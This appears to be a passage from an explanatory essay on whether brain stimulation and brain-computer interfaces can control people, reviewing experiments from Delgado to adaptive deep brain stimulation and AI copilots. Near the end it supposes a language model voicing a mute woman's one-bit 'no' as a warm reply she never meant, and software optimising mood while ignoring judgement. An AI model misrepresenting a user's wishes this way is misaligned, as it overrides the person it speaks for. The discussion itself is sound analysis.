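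Patients usually could not prevent the movement that stimulation caused. One of Delgado's patients clenched his fist even though he tried to resist, and said, "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." Delgado claimed that electrical stimulation of appropriate intensity "always prevailed over free will". This is roughly true of his example, a bending hand, but it doesn't follow that a stronger current would have made the patient perform a deliberate act such as signing a cheque.

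When Penfield stimulated the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, some patients heard music or relived what seemed to be scenes from their past. Penfield and Phanor Perot (1963), in *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience*, reported such experiences in 40 of 520 patients. The experiences were vivid, but Penfield could not choose which song a patient would hear. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he wrote that he had found no place in the cortex where stimulation would make a patient believe or decide something. He had unusually wide experience, but he stimulated for seconds at a time, and only where the surgery gave him a reason to look.

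Stimulation can also make a person want to move. In *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation*, Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) tested 13 patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain because of epilepsy. In some, a weak current to the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare actions, caused an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current at the same place could produce the movement itself. Such an urge is more specific than a mood, but it concerns a limb and has little to do with the person's plans.

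### Rage, determination and pleasure

Delgado implanted electrodes in about 25 people over two decades, most of them with schizophrenia or epilepsy. One patient, J. P., was a woman of about 20 living in a ward for the criminally insane. In fits of rage, she had attacked two people with a knife or scissors. While she was playing the guitar and singing, Delgado's team sent 1.2 milliamps to an electrode contact in her right amygdala. In the seventh second she threw the guitar, attacked the wall and then paced about for several minutes before calming down. The team got the same result on two different days.

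Delgado said that these outbursts resembled the ones J. P. already had. The electrode set off something her brain was prone to do, and the same current might not have enraged someone without her illness. Stimulating the amygdala reduced aggression in another patient. No one chose the wall as the target of J. P.'s outburst, either. Delgado dismissed the idea of soldiers with implants who would kill on command, because stimulation might raise or lower aggression but could not direct it "to any specific target".

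In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a gentler feeling, found by accident, in *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation of the Human Cingulate Gyrus*. Their two patients had electrodes in the middle of the brain, again because of epilepsy. When the doctors stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, both patients sensed a coming challenge and felt determined to get through it. One compared it to driving into a storm. Their hearts beat faster and they had sensations in the chest. The feeling didn't appear when the doctors only pretended to stimulate, or when they used electrode contacts about five millimetres away.

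The sham stimulation makes this better evidence than most of Delgado's, although there were only two patients. The feeling of determination had no particular goal, so a person could be determined to finish a marathon, leave a husband or resist the people operating the electrode.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans (not the Heath who attacked electronic parole), studied pleasure. From 1950 he implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients, and he later let a few of them stimulate themselves. One young man, known as B-19, pressed the button that stimulated his septal region, near the front of the brain, as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff disconnected it. In 1972 Heath reported trying to change this man's homosexuality by using septal stimulation and arranging for him to have sex with a female prostitute. The evidence that his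 orientation changed is very poor, because he was the only patient, there was no comparison, and the follow-up relied on what he told the people who were trying to change him.

Heath's programme is now a standard example of unethical research. B-19's attraction to men was not an illness. Many of the patients were so ill, and so dependent on the hospital, that their agreement meant little, and surgeons exposed them to the risks of brain surgery for uncertain benefit. Alan Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane Electrical Brain Stimulation Program*, concluded that the experiments were dubious even by the standards of their time. They still provide some evidence that people can find brain stimulation rewarding. B-19 wanted the button very much, so anyone who controlled it would have had some power over him. But that power would have come from withholding the button, as a drug dealer might withhold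 drugs, rather than from directly controlling his actions.

### Mood and gambling in patients with implants

DBS has given researchers far more patients to observe, most of whom have Parkinson's disease. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a bean-sized structure close to circuits that deal with emotion and reward. A current meant to improve movement can therefore affect those circuits too.

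*Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation*, by Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues (1999), describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When doctors switched on one contact of the electrode in her brain, she leaned over, began to cry and said that she no longer wished to live. Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after they switched it off, and for a few minutes she joked with the examiner. The despair returned when they tested the contact again. Stimulation through another contact, a few millimetres higher on the same electrode, relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without affecting her mood.

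Anyone able to select that contact could have made this woman miserable at will. But reactions like hers are rare. Brian Appleby and colleagues (2007), in a meta-analysis of psychiatric effects, found depression in 2 to 4 per cent of patients after DBS and mania in 0.9 to 1.7 per cent. Yasin Temel and colleagues (2006), in an earlier review of only the subthalamic nucleus, found higher rates of 8 per cent for depression and 4 per cent for mania or its milder form. Valerie Voon and colleagues (2008) surveyed centres that had treated 5,311 patients and counted 24 suicides and 48 attempts. These figures include people who became depressed because of the disease, a reduction in medication or disappointment with the operation, so the current caused only some of the cases.

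Compulsive behaviour such as gambling can stop or start after DBS. Drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward, can cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease and found at least one of these problems in 13.6 per cent, including gambling in 5 per cent. Patients who have DBS can often take less of the drug. Aristide Merola and colleagues (2017) followed 150 patients for an average of about four years after surgery. Before surgery, 26 had a problem of this kind. The problem went away in 18 of them, but 11 other patients developed one for the first time. The share of patients affected fell from 17.3 to 12.7 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

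A randomised trial is more informative because it compares patients who had surgery with similar patients who didn't. In the EARLYSTIM trial, 251 patients received either stimulation with medication or medication alone. Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues (2018) found that after two years, behaviours such as gambling and overspending had decreased in the stimulation group compared with the medication-only group. Two patients in the stimulation group and one in the medication-only group killed themselves, too few to tell whether stimulation affected the risk of suicide.

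Brain stimulation can occasionally change a person's taste in music. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. After he received deep brain stimulation in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, he began to listen to Johnny Cash and almost nobody else. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. The device caused the preference, but nobody chose it, and his doctors would not have known how to make him prefer a different musician.

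### Valenstein's objection

These results would not have surprised Valenstein. In *Brain Control* he gave five reasons why the effects of stimulation are hard to predict. Schleim lists them as follows:

- Surgeons can place electrodes with only limited precision.
- Brains differ from one person to the next.
- People's personalities and histories affect how they respond.
- The same person responds differently in different situations.
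- Responses change over time as people learn.

Valenstein knew about the last two from his own experiments. In 1968 he, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski stimulated the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hunger and thirst, in rats. Some rats ate whenever the current came on, which suggested that the electrode was stimulating a centre for hunger. The experimenters then took the food away and continued the stimulation for many hours, with water and a piece of wood in the cage. Most of these rats began to drink or gnaw when the current came on, and they often kept the new behaviour when the food came back. With the same current and the electrode in the same place, the behaviour depended on what was available and what the rat had got used to doing.

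Valenstein also doubted that anyone could suppress aggression without damaging abilities that people value, because the brain does not separate the two. He called the opposite view a "modern phrenology". If he was right, a device that removed Marek's fury might also reduce his ability to stand up to a bully. Horgan notes that Delgado had made many of the same points about the limits of stimulation, despite his grand plans for society. Both men saw unreliable results, and Delgado limited his research on people partly because outcomes varied so much between patients, and sometimes within the same patient.

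INHN's *A Distinguished but Controversial Career* is harsher, and says that stimulation was imprecise, its results were poorly replicated and it had no therapeutic use. This is a fair criticism of many psychiatric experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, but too harsh on stimulation in general, since deep brain stimulation later became an established treatment for Parkinson's disease.

Some of Valenstein's five reasons have weakened. Surgeons now use scans to place electrodes to within a millimetre or two, and they can test the contacts on each patient until they find one that works. Ultrasound has also become more precise. In *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits* (2025), Eleanor Martin, Bradley Treeby and colleagues aimed it through the skulls of seven volunteers at a small part of the thalamus that relays visual signals. One pattern of pulses reduced activity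 in the visual cortex for at least 40 minutes, but the volunteers did not notice any change in what they saw.

People still differ in how they respond to stimulation. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review of implanted, magnetic, electrical and ultrasound methods, Lu and Miao (2026) write that the best settings can vary significantly between people and in the same person over time. They add that responses to methods that work from outside the skull vary more from person to person than responses to implants. Lorusso and colleagues also describe unpredictable effects as a continuing problem. Engineers now adjust the stimulation to each patient, sometimes automatically. This may overcome much of the variation when the aim is to reduce a tremor, which a device can measure. It helps less when someone wants a patient to reach a particular decision, because nobody knows which brain signal to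 aim for.

### Changing a choice or a belief

Researchers have used brain stimulation to shift some choices in the laboratory. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (2006), Daria Knoch and colleagues had volunteers play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many people reject very unequal offers as unfair, even though they lose money by doing so. The experimenters used magnetic pulses on some of the second players to reduce activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. These players accepted about 45 per cent of the most unfair offers, compared with about 9 per cent among those who received sham stimulation. The players who received the pulses still judged the offers to be unfair.

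This is a large influence on a choice with real money at stake, but it is well short of control. The players still rejected more than half of the most unfair offers, and the experimenters could not have used the same pulses to make them reject fair ones.

Jie Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make people more generous by passing weak alternating currents through the scalps of 44 volunteers to synchronise rhythms in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain. The volunteers gave away somewhat more money during the stimulation. As in the ultimatum game, they made a simple decision many times, from options the experimenters had fixed, whereas Ines has more than two options and can take longer to decide.

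Belief has proved harder to change. In *Neuromodulation of Group Prejudice and Religious Belief*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2016) used magnetic pulses to suppress the posterior medial frontal cortex in some of 38 students and gave the rest sham stimulation. All the students were asked to think about death and then rate their religious beliefs. Those who had received the real stimulation expressed about a third less belief, and were kinder about an immigrant who had criticised the United States. Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with a better comparison. They again found that suppression reduced religious belief in people who had thought about death, but it had no effect on belief in those who hadn't, or on group bias.

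The pulses therefore seem to have weakened one response to a frightening thought. Installing a new belief would be much harder, because it would have to fit with everything else the person thinks. Suppose somebody could implant in Ines the thought "my employer will double my pay". She would remember that nobody had told her so, check her contract and probably drop the idea. A controller would need to give her a false memory of a conversation, remove her doubts about it, and then do the same for whatever else she checked.

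### Predicting a choice

Control through feedback also requires sensing what the brain is doing. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues scanned 14 volunteers who pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. The volunteers reported when they had decided by naming the letter on a screen at that moment. A computer program that looked for patterns in their brain activity could predict, up to seven seconds before the reported decision, which button they would press. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

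Such a prediction carries little information. If the two choices are equally likely and a prediction is right with probability *p*, it supplies 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. That is about 0.03 bits at 60 per cent and about 0.28 at 80 per cent, compared with one bit for a prediction that is always right. The scanner may not have been necessary. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) showed that a program could predict about as well from a person's previous button presses alone, because people are bad at choosing at random.

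Electrodes inside the brain can predict decisions more accurately over shorter periods. Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman (2011) recorded from single neurons in 12 patients with epilepsy, who pressed a button when they wished and then said when they had first felt the urge to. A program using the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area could predict with more than 80 per cent accuracy that a decision was coming, 700 milliseconds before the patients said they felt the urge. In November 2025, *Nature* reported on Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman whose implant detected her intention to play a piano key a few hundred milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

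A person can still cancel a movement after a computer detects their brain preparing it. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues asked volunteers to try to press a pedal before a computer could predict the movement from brain activity recorded at the scalp and show a stop signal. The volunteers could cancel the movement if the stop signal appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin.

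In all these experiments, people repeat trivial actions many times so that the program can learn what comes before each one. Ines will resign from this job at most once, so a program would have no earlier resignations to learn from. Her employer would probably learn more from her searches for vacancies than from her neurons. A prediction half a second before a finger moves might let a device block the movement, as with Ines's keystroke, but she would have decided to resign long before then.

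### What researchers have produced in people

The table covers electrical and magnetic stimulation. "Reliably" means that the effect recurs when researchers stimulate the same place in the same person, which is easier to achieve than getting the same effect in everyone.

| Effect | Produced in humans? | How reliably? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | Yes | Very reliably for simple movements such as a closing fist, but not for skilled actions | Penfield's operations and Delgado's patients |
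| Sensation | Yes | Reliably for tingling; scenes and music are uncommon and nobody can choose them | Penfield's operations, including 40 of 520 patients with vivid experiences |
| Mood | Yes | Repeatable in some patients, with large differences between people | The woman described by Bejjani and colleagues, J. P.'s rage, and reviews of DBS |
| Urge | Yes | Repeatable for an urge to move in some patients; gambling and similar urges are occasional side effects | Fried and colleagues (1991), Parvizi's two patients on determination, and Merola and colleagues |
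| Specific choice | Only made more or less likely | Moderate effects on average in laboratory games; none makes a chosen answer certain | Knoch and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues |
| Belief | One belief weakened slightly; no chosen belief installed | Weak, and only in people who had thought about death | Holbrook and colleagues, and Penfield's failure to find a site for belief |

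## What changes when software decides on the stimulation?

In most of those experiments, a person decided when to switch on the current and watched what happened. In closed-loop stimulation, software makes that decision repeatedly, while the patient is out shopping or asleep. The electrode is no more precise than before, but somebody has to choose the software's goal in advance, and nobody checks each adjustment.

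### From signal to pulse

Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease is a fairly simple example. Its loop has five steps:

1. An electrode in the subthalamic nucleus records the combined electrical activity of the neurons around it.
2. Software measures the strength of the beta rhythm, which has 13 to 30 cycles a second. This is the marker, a signal that stands in for the symptoms. It tends to be strong when a patient is stiff and slow.
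3. The software compares the marker with a threshold that a clinician has set.
4. It raises or lowers the current, within limits that the clinician has also set.
5. The new current changes the brain's activity, and the loop starts again.

Lu and Miao put the delay in such a loop at about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

With a single threshold, the device raises the current when the marker is above the threshold and lowers it when the marker is below. With two thresholds, it raises the current when the marker is above the upper one, lowers it when the marker is below the lower one, and leaves it unchanged in between, so that it doesn't react to every small fluctuation. A more elaborate controller calculates the error, which is the difference between the marker and its target, and sets the current using a weighted sum of the error, its running total and its rate of change. It therefore responds to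 how bad the problem is, how long it has lasted and whether it is getting worse.

Some devices use a learned model, which estimates the patient's state from many features of the signal at once. Researchers train it on recordings matched with ratings of the patient's symptoms. Lu and Miao distinguish estimating a state from deciding what to do about it. A device can use a learned model to estimate how depressed someone is while following a fixed rule about when to stimulate. A learned model is harder to check, because even its makers may not know why it classed the patient as depressed at a particular moment. But the device can still only adjust the current. It is closed-ended in Winning's sense, since it can't look for other ways to improve the patient's mood, such as telephoning a friend.

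### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

ADAPT-PD was an international trial that compared ordinary continuous stimulation with single-threshold and dual-threshold adaptive DBS in people with Parkinson's disease. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes its methods. Stanslaski worked for Medtronic, which makes the device. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the comparisons were unblinded, so patients' expectations may have affected the results.

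The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* accepts that the trial showed the method to be feasible and safe over long periods, but lists several reasons for caution. The trial enrolled 68 people, but the analysis left out about a third of them because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor to guide it. Only 30 tolerated both kinds of control. Adaptive stimulation worked better than continuous stimulation in roughly 45 to 65 per cent of patients, depending on the kind of control, and nobody can yet predict which ones. Forty-three people chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Those who went back to continuous stimulation left the study, so the long-term results describe people who already liked adaptive stimulation.

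In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, although Lu and Miao's review of September 2026 still lists the technique as investigational in the United States. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients who used a commercially available version at home and rated their symptoms during two weeks each of continuous and adaptive stimulation. As a group they felt better overall with the adaptive mode, but the improvement in movement could have been due to chance. Individually, only three clearly improved. Six kept the adaptive mode, though all of them knew which mode they were using.

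These results suggest a modest improvement on a treatment that already worked. The software's control over the patient is also modest. Clinicians choose the goal, the marker and the limits, and the software sets the current within those limits. Even if it works perfectly, it only helps the patient move more easily and doesn't decide where they go.

### A marker for one woman's depression

Depression is a harder case, partly because fixed stimulation has had mixed results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes a trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, and another in which more than 80 per cent responded after six months, though everyone in it knew they were receiving stimulation. Two later, larger trials stopped early because patients receiving stimulation were doing no better than the comparison groups. One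 possible reason is that depressed patients differ in where and when they need stimulation.

Katherine Scangos and colleagues tested this idea on a 36-year-old woman in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021). To find a marker, they placed temporary electrodes in several brain areas associated with depression and looked for activity that changed with her symptoms. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that strong gamma activity, a fast rhythm, in the amygdala on both sides of her brain was enough to identify the times when her symptoms were severe. After surgeons fitted a permanent device, the marker was 87 per cent accurate and accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in a standard depression score.

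When the device detected this activity, it stimulated the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward and motivation. Lu and Miao describe the patient's remission as rapid and sustained. Scangos and her colleagues used the patient's reports of how she felt to set the goal, and the software decided when to deliver a pulse.

We can't tell from one recovery how often the method would work or whether the timing of the pulses mattered. To test the timing, researchers would have to give patients the same number of pulses at random times and see whether they did worse. Five years later, Lu and Miao still classed closed-loop DBS for depression as exploratory and gave this one patient as its main result.

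Her marker may not work for other people either. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a trial in which Sameer Sheth's laboratory recorded brain activity from three people with severe depression for nine days and frequently asked them how they felt. In these patients, more high-frequency activity across the prefrontal regions went with milder depression, whereas in Scangos's patient, high-frequency activity in the amygdala went with more severe symptoms. Anyone who wanted to steer a stranger's mood by this method would first need days of recordings and a truthful account of how the stranger felt.

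### How a loop can go wrong by itself

A loop can steer someone badly even when everyone involved means well. The simplest cause is a misread marker. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on adaptive DBS. One researcher imagined a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The device mistakes her happiness for hypomania, a mild form of mania, and turns down the stimulation. She becomes depressed or her symptoms return.

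Such false alarms could be common even with a good marker, because true hypomania is rare. Likewise, most alarms about the paroled burglar would have been false, because he was usually just shopping.

The signal can also contain electrical activity from something other than the symptom, such as a movement or a heartbeat. If the software treats this as beta activity, it may raise the current when the patient doesn't need it. The clinicians who treated the eight patients at home had to deal with this kind of "artifact-related maladaptation".

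Better sensors would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't help if the software had the wrong goal. Suppose a device for depression has three settings, and clinicians have scored their effects on one patient's mood and judgement out of 10:

| Setting | Mood | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 3 |

Software that chooses by mood alone picks C. The patient feels marvellous and lends her savings to a man she met on a train. The sensors worked and the software achieved its goal, but the people who wrote the goal left out judgement. If they add a rule that judgement must be at least 6, the software picks B instead.

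They could instead tell the software to maximise a weighted average, *w* × mood + (1 − *w*) × judgement. With equal weights, B scores higher, at 7.5 to C's 6. But C scores higher whenever *w* is more than 5/7, or about 0.71, so a designer who cared a great deal about mood could bring back the original problem. A floor is safer because it keeps judgement from falling below 6, however much mood would improve. But applying a floor requires measuring judgement, which a device that records only a marker for mood cannot do.

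The example is invented, but the danger is real. Muñoz and colleagues note that too much stimulation of the ventral striatum could cause mania and risk-taking. One of the researchers they interviewed worried about unnoticed side effects from "an adaptive system that's not tuned to the right outcome". Choosing a goal involves trade-offs in Parkinson's disease too. In Helen Bronte-Stewart's experiments on patients whose feet freeze while walking, stimulation at 60 pulses a second improved their walking but not their tremor or slowness. Software that measured only walking would have recorded this as a complete success. A loop can also reach its target without helping at all, as when Delgado's equipment nearly abolished the spindles in Paddy's amygdala and left her listless.

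Asking the patient may not reveal the mistake. On setting C, she would report that she had never been better and might refuse to let anyone change the setting. Her report is good evidence about her mood, which the software already tracks, but poor evidence about her judgement. She could agree to the floor beforehand, while on setting B, and ask a relative to tell the clinic if she started behaving strangely.

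Nobody is controlling what the patient does on setting C. By holding her mood at 9, the software has made her easier for the man on the train to manipulate, but it has no goal involving him and couldn't have made her lend to him.

Deciding what mood to aim for is also hard. One of the researchers pointed out that normal for someone with a tremor means no tremor, but it is much less clear how anxious a person ought to be about dirt or untidiness. Lavazza, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, warns that people who claim to know someone's "true self", or the right pattern of activity in someone's brain, can use that claim to justify almost any interference. If a clinic wrote a target mood into software without asking the patient what she wanted, that would be a small example.

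### Software that guesses what the user wants

The software described so far sends signals into the brain, but software can also turn brain signals into actions. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes work by engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, on devices that record from the scalp. The signals these devices record are so noisy that using them to move a cursor or a robotic arm is slow and frustrating. But people usually move towards something, such as a button or a cup, so the engineers added a second program, a "copilot", that works out what the user is probably aiming for and helps them reach it.

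Four people took part, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. He moved a cursor by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still. One copilot helped guide the cursor to targets on a screen. Another used a camera to find coloured blocks on a table and the crosses that marked where they could go. Once the user steered the robotic arm to within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the arm picked it up by itself.

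The copilot's help made a large difference. In the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the paralysed man failed in all 32 attempts to move a single block without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants improved from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the paralysed man could move four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, and could not complete this task without it. His performance in tasks such as moving a cursor improved almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

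In these tests, participants tried to go for the target or block that the experimenters had chosen. The copilot had to infer that goal from a short list drawn up by the engineers, and it sometimes failed. An early version of the arm software, which scored the possible goals partly by the direction of the user's movement, once picked up a block the man did not want. He could correct a misplaced block by picking it up again, but a mistake with a sent email or a cup of hot tea would be harder to undo.

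The experiment also didn't test what happens when a user wants something that isn't on the list, such as sweeping all the blocks onto the floor. Lee and colleagues say that when a task has no set goals, as in free drawing, their system reverts to an ordinary BCI. That works if the software can tell that the user no longer wants anything on the list.

What the software has learned about people's usual goals can outweigh a weak brain signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal, given a brain signal, is proportional to how well the goal explains the signal multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. Suppose a man can reach for water or crisps. His brain signal fits crisps better, by 60 to 40, but the software has learned that people in his position want water 80 per cent of the time. The weight for water is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and for crisps it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The software therefore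 calculates a 73 per cent probability that he wants water, and reaches for it. If the signal had favoured crisps by 95 to 5, the probability of crisps would have been 83 per cent, and the software would have reached for them instead.

The copilot for the robotic arm used a simpler rule, but in any system that combines a weak signal with expectations, a noisier signal makes the result depend more on whoever supplied the expectations. A company that adjusted them slightly in favour of its own drinks would influence what its customers drank. It would not control them, since a customer could push the wrong bottle away or try again. People who have no other way to move or speak are the least able to do so, and engineers are designing these systems for them.

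Even so, the paralysed man did more with the copilot than without it. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), a co-author of the study said that such a device could let people do daily tasks for which they now need constant help from carers. Carers also sometimes guess wrong about what someone wants.

### Adding a language model

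A language model could take on much more open-ended goals than moving blocks. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents built on language models should become active partners of people who use BCIs. These agents are software that can plan and use other tools as well as interpret signals. One example, NeuroChat, is a tutor that estimates a learner's engagement from their brain activity and makes the lesson easier or harder in response. The learner chooses what to study, but the designers decided that the tutor should respond to engagement, which can be high even when the lesson teaches very little.

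Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that users would have to watch constantly for the model's mistakes. This would tire anyone, especially people who can send only a few signals a minute to correct the model. Chen and colleagues reply that agents can report how confident they are, ask when a signal is ambiguous, and learn from corrections. These suggestions are sensible, but answering each question uses some of the user's few signals. An agent that asked about everything would be as slow as the device it replaced, so designers would have to let it act on some guesses.

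The problem is clearest when a language model speaks for someone. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes this as "agency erosion in translation". A BCI reduces a complicated state of mind to a simple signal, such as yes or no. The language model then interprets the signal using the situation, the user's history and its training, and writes a polished sentence that may say something the user never meant.

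Suppose a woman who can't speak hears her brother ask whether he should visit on Sunday, and her device detects a no, which carries at most one bit of information. The model produces "I'm a bit tired this week, but I'd love to see you soon." It adds the tiredness, the affection and the invitation, perhaps because most people are polite to their brothers. If she is angry with him, the reply offers a reconciliation she didn't choose. She could object if the device showed her the sentence before speaking it, but she might let it pass because correcting it would take five minutes.

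Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov also warn of "cognitive paternalism", where a system that senses a user's mental state keeps the user comfortable when they would gain more from struggling. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't report an experiment showing that users lost anything this way. The mechanism is plausible, though, because current scalp recordings convey so little that a model has to make up most of its output.

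### Software that moves the user's muscles

A system at the University of Chicago lets a language model choose how to move a person's body. Electrodes on the skin contract the muscles underneath, so the system needs no brain implant. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller in Germany who can't open a window. She asks for help aloud. The system combines her request with her location, her posture and a picture from a camera in her glasses. The language model writes instructions for opening the window, turns them into movements and selects muscles to stimulate. The system announces what it is going to move and, once she agrees, moves her hand and arm to turn the handle and pull. She can stop it by speaking or by moving against the stimulation.

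The model chooses how to reach the goal the user sets, but a separate program with fixed rules limits that choice. For the German window, the model's plan was to turn the wrist through 180 degrees, which a wrist can't do, so the program used the elbow and shoulder as well. No instruction from the model can override the program, which makes it rather like the floor on judgement. But joint limits are easy to write down, and the program would not stop a physically comfortable but unwise movement, such as opening the window in a storm.

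Ho and colleagues tested the system on 12 people, who each tried six tasks, including opening a window and taking photographs with a disposable camera. In five of the tasks, the experimenters deliberately began with wrong instructions, such as shaking the hand that wasn't holding the spray can. Participants still reached the goal in 92 per cent of all trials. They often noticed that something was wrong and asked the system to revise its instructions. Others ignored the faulty step or made the movement with the correct hand instead.

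This is good evidence that people can remain critical of a machine that is moving their arms, at least in a laboratory where they know what they are trying to do and nothing serious depends on it. The participants also did some of the work themselves, since the stimulation was often too weak or imprecise to finish the task. But a few found reasons for movements that the experimenters had deliberately added as meaningless. One decided that a bend of the elbow was meant to bring the camera's viewfinder to his eye. Someone who readily explains away a machine's mistakes like this will be slower to correct them.

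The person's authority here comes from the request, the confirmation and the ability to stop. All three are features of the software, and someone could remove them without changing the electrodes. The system would then be much like the one Ines's employer used to press her finger onto a key, but it could produce far more movements.

### Do patients lose autonomy?

In the interviews by Muñoz and colleagues, 13 of the 23 researchers (57 per cent) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. Some thought patients might feel that a computer was controlling them, and that this would be worse for psychiatric patients because people regard a mood, unlike a tremor, as part of themselves. Another researcher asked whether anyone can fully consent to a treatment that changes from moment to moment, usually without the patient noticing.

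The figure measures how many researchers raised the issue, not how many patients lost autonomy. Some of these researchers were reassured that patients in their trials could switch back to conventional stimulation at any time. Muñoz and colleagues also point out that some interviewees did not clearly distinguish autonomy from the feeling of having it. Patients may want less control than ethicists expect. In a 2016 study that Muñoz and colleagues cite, most patients with conventional DBS preferred their clinicians to control the settings.

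Giving patients more control could also harm some of them. If a device stimulates the brain's reward system, a patient might turn it up for pleasure. Several researchers were therefore reluctant to give much control to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but were more willing to give it to patients with tremor. Others wanted to prevent clinicians from changing the stimulation without the patient's permission. One suggested that the device could warn patients before it adjusted itself and let them refuse. This would work if the device adjusted itself a few times a day, but would be unbearable if it did so every few seconds.

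For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had taken part in an Australian trial of an implant that predicted seizures. The implant recorded brain activity, and a handheld unit warned them when a seizure was likely. The implant delivered no stimulation, so the patients decided what to do about each warning. Some felt more confident and more in control of their lives, because they could take medication or avoid dangerous activities in time. Others found the device distressing and felt that they had lost control.

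Some of the patients who benefited came to rely on the warnings, then lost them when the trial ended and surgeons removed the implants. One woman came to regard hers as part of herself and tried to keep it. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a device can become very important to someone without directing them. Whoever decided whether she could keep it had considerable power over her, much as Rivermind has over Amanda. Of the DBS researchers interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues, 39 per cent raised the question of what happens to patients after a trial. One team planned to give its patients rechargeable devices that would continue ordinary stimulation, but no equivalent was available to someone who depended on a prediction.

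The woman's loss is also evidence of how much the device had given her. Defenders of adaptive implants argue that illness itself takes away autonomy, so relieving it can restore more autonomy than the device removes. Muñoz and colleagues accept that this is possible. A man whose hands shake too much to write can't carry out many of his own decisions, and a severely depressed woman may be unable to care enough about any decision to make it. If software keeps their symptoms down, they give up some control over the stimulation but gain more control over their daily lives. People with pacemakers make a similar exchange and seldom feel controlled by the device.

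This argument is strong for a device that stops a tremor, because the man can still judge whether the treatment suits him. It is weaker for a device that changes mood, because the change may affect how he judges the treatment. The patient on setting C has also had complete relief from her depression.

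## Would people know that they were being steered?

The patient on setting C has no complaint about her device, so she has no reason to switch it off. People who notice that something is steering them can resist it or ask for help, so a controller needs less power if nobody notices it.

The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action oneself. People can have this feeling about things they did not cause, and can lack it about things their own bodies have just done. Surgeons and engineers have deliberately caused both errors.

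### Wanting to move, and moving without knowing it

*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes how surgeons stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. A current to the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot on the left side of the body. A current on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips or talk. A 76-year-old man who had not moved described "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth", according to Discover. When the surgeons raised the current, patients believed that they had moved. A 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved, although the researchers detected no movement.

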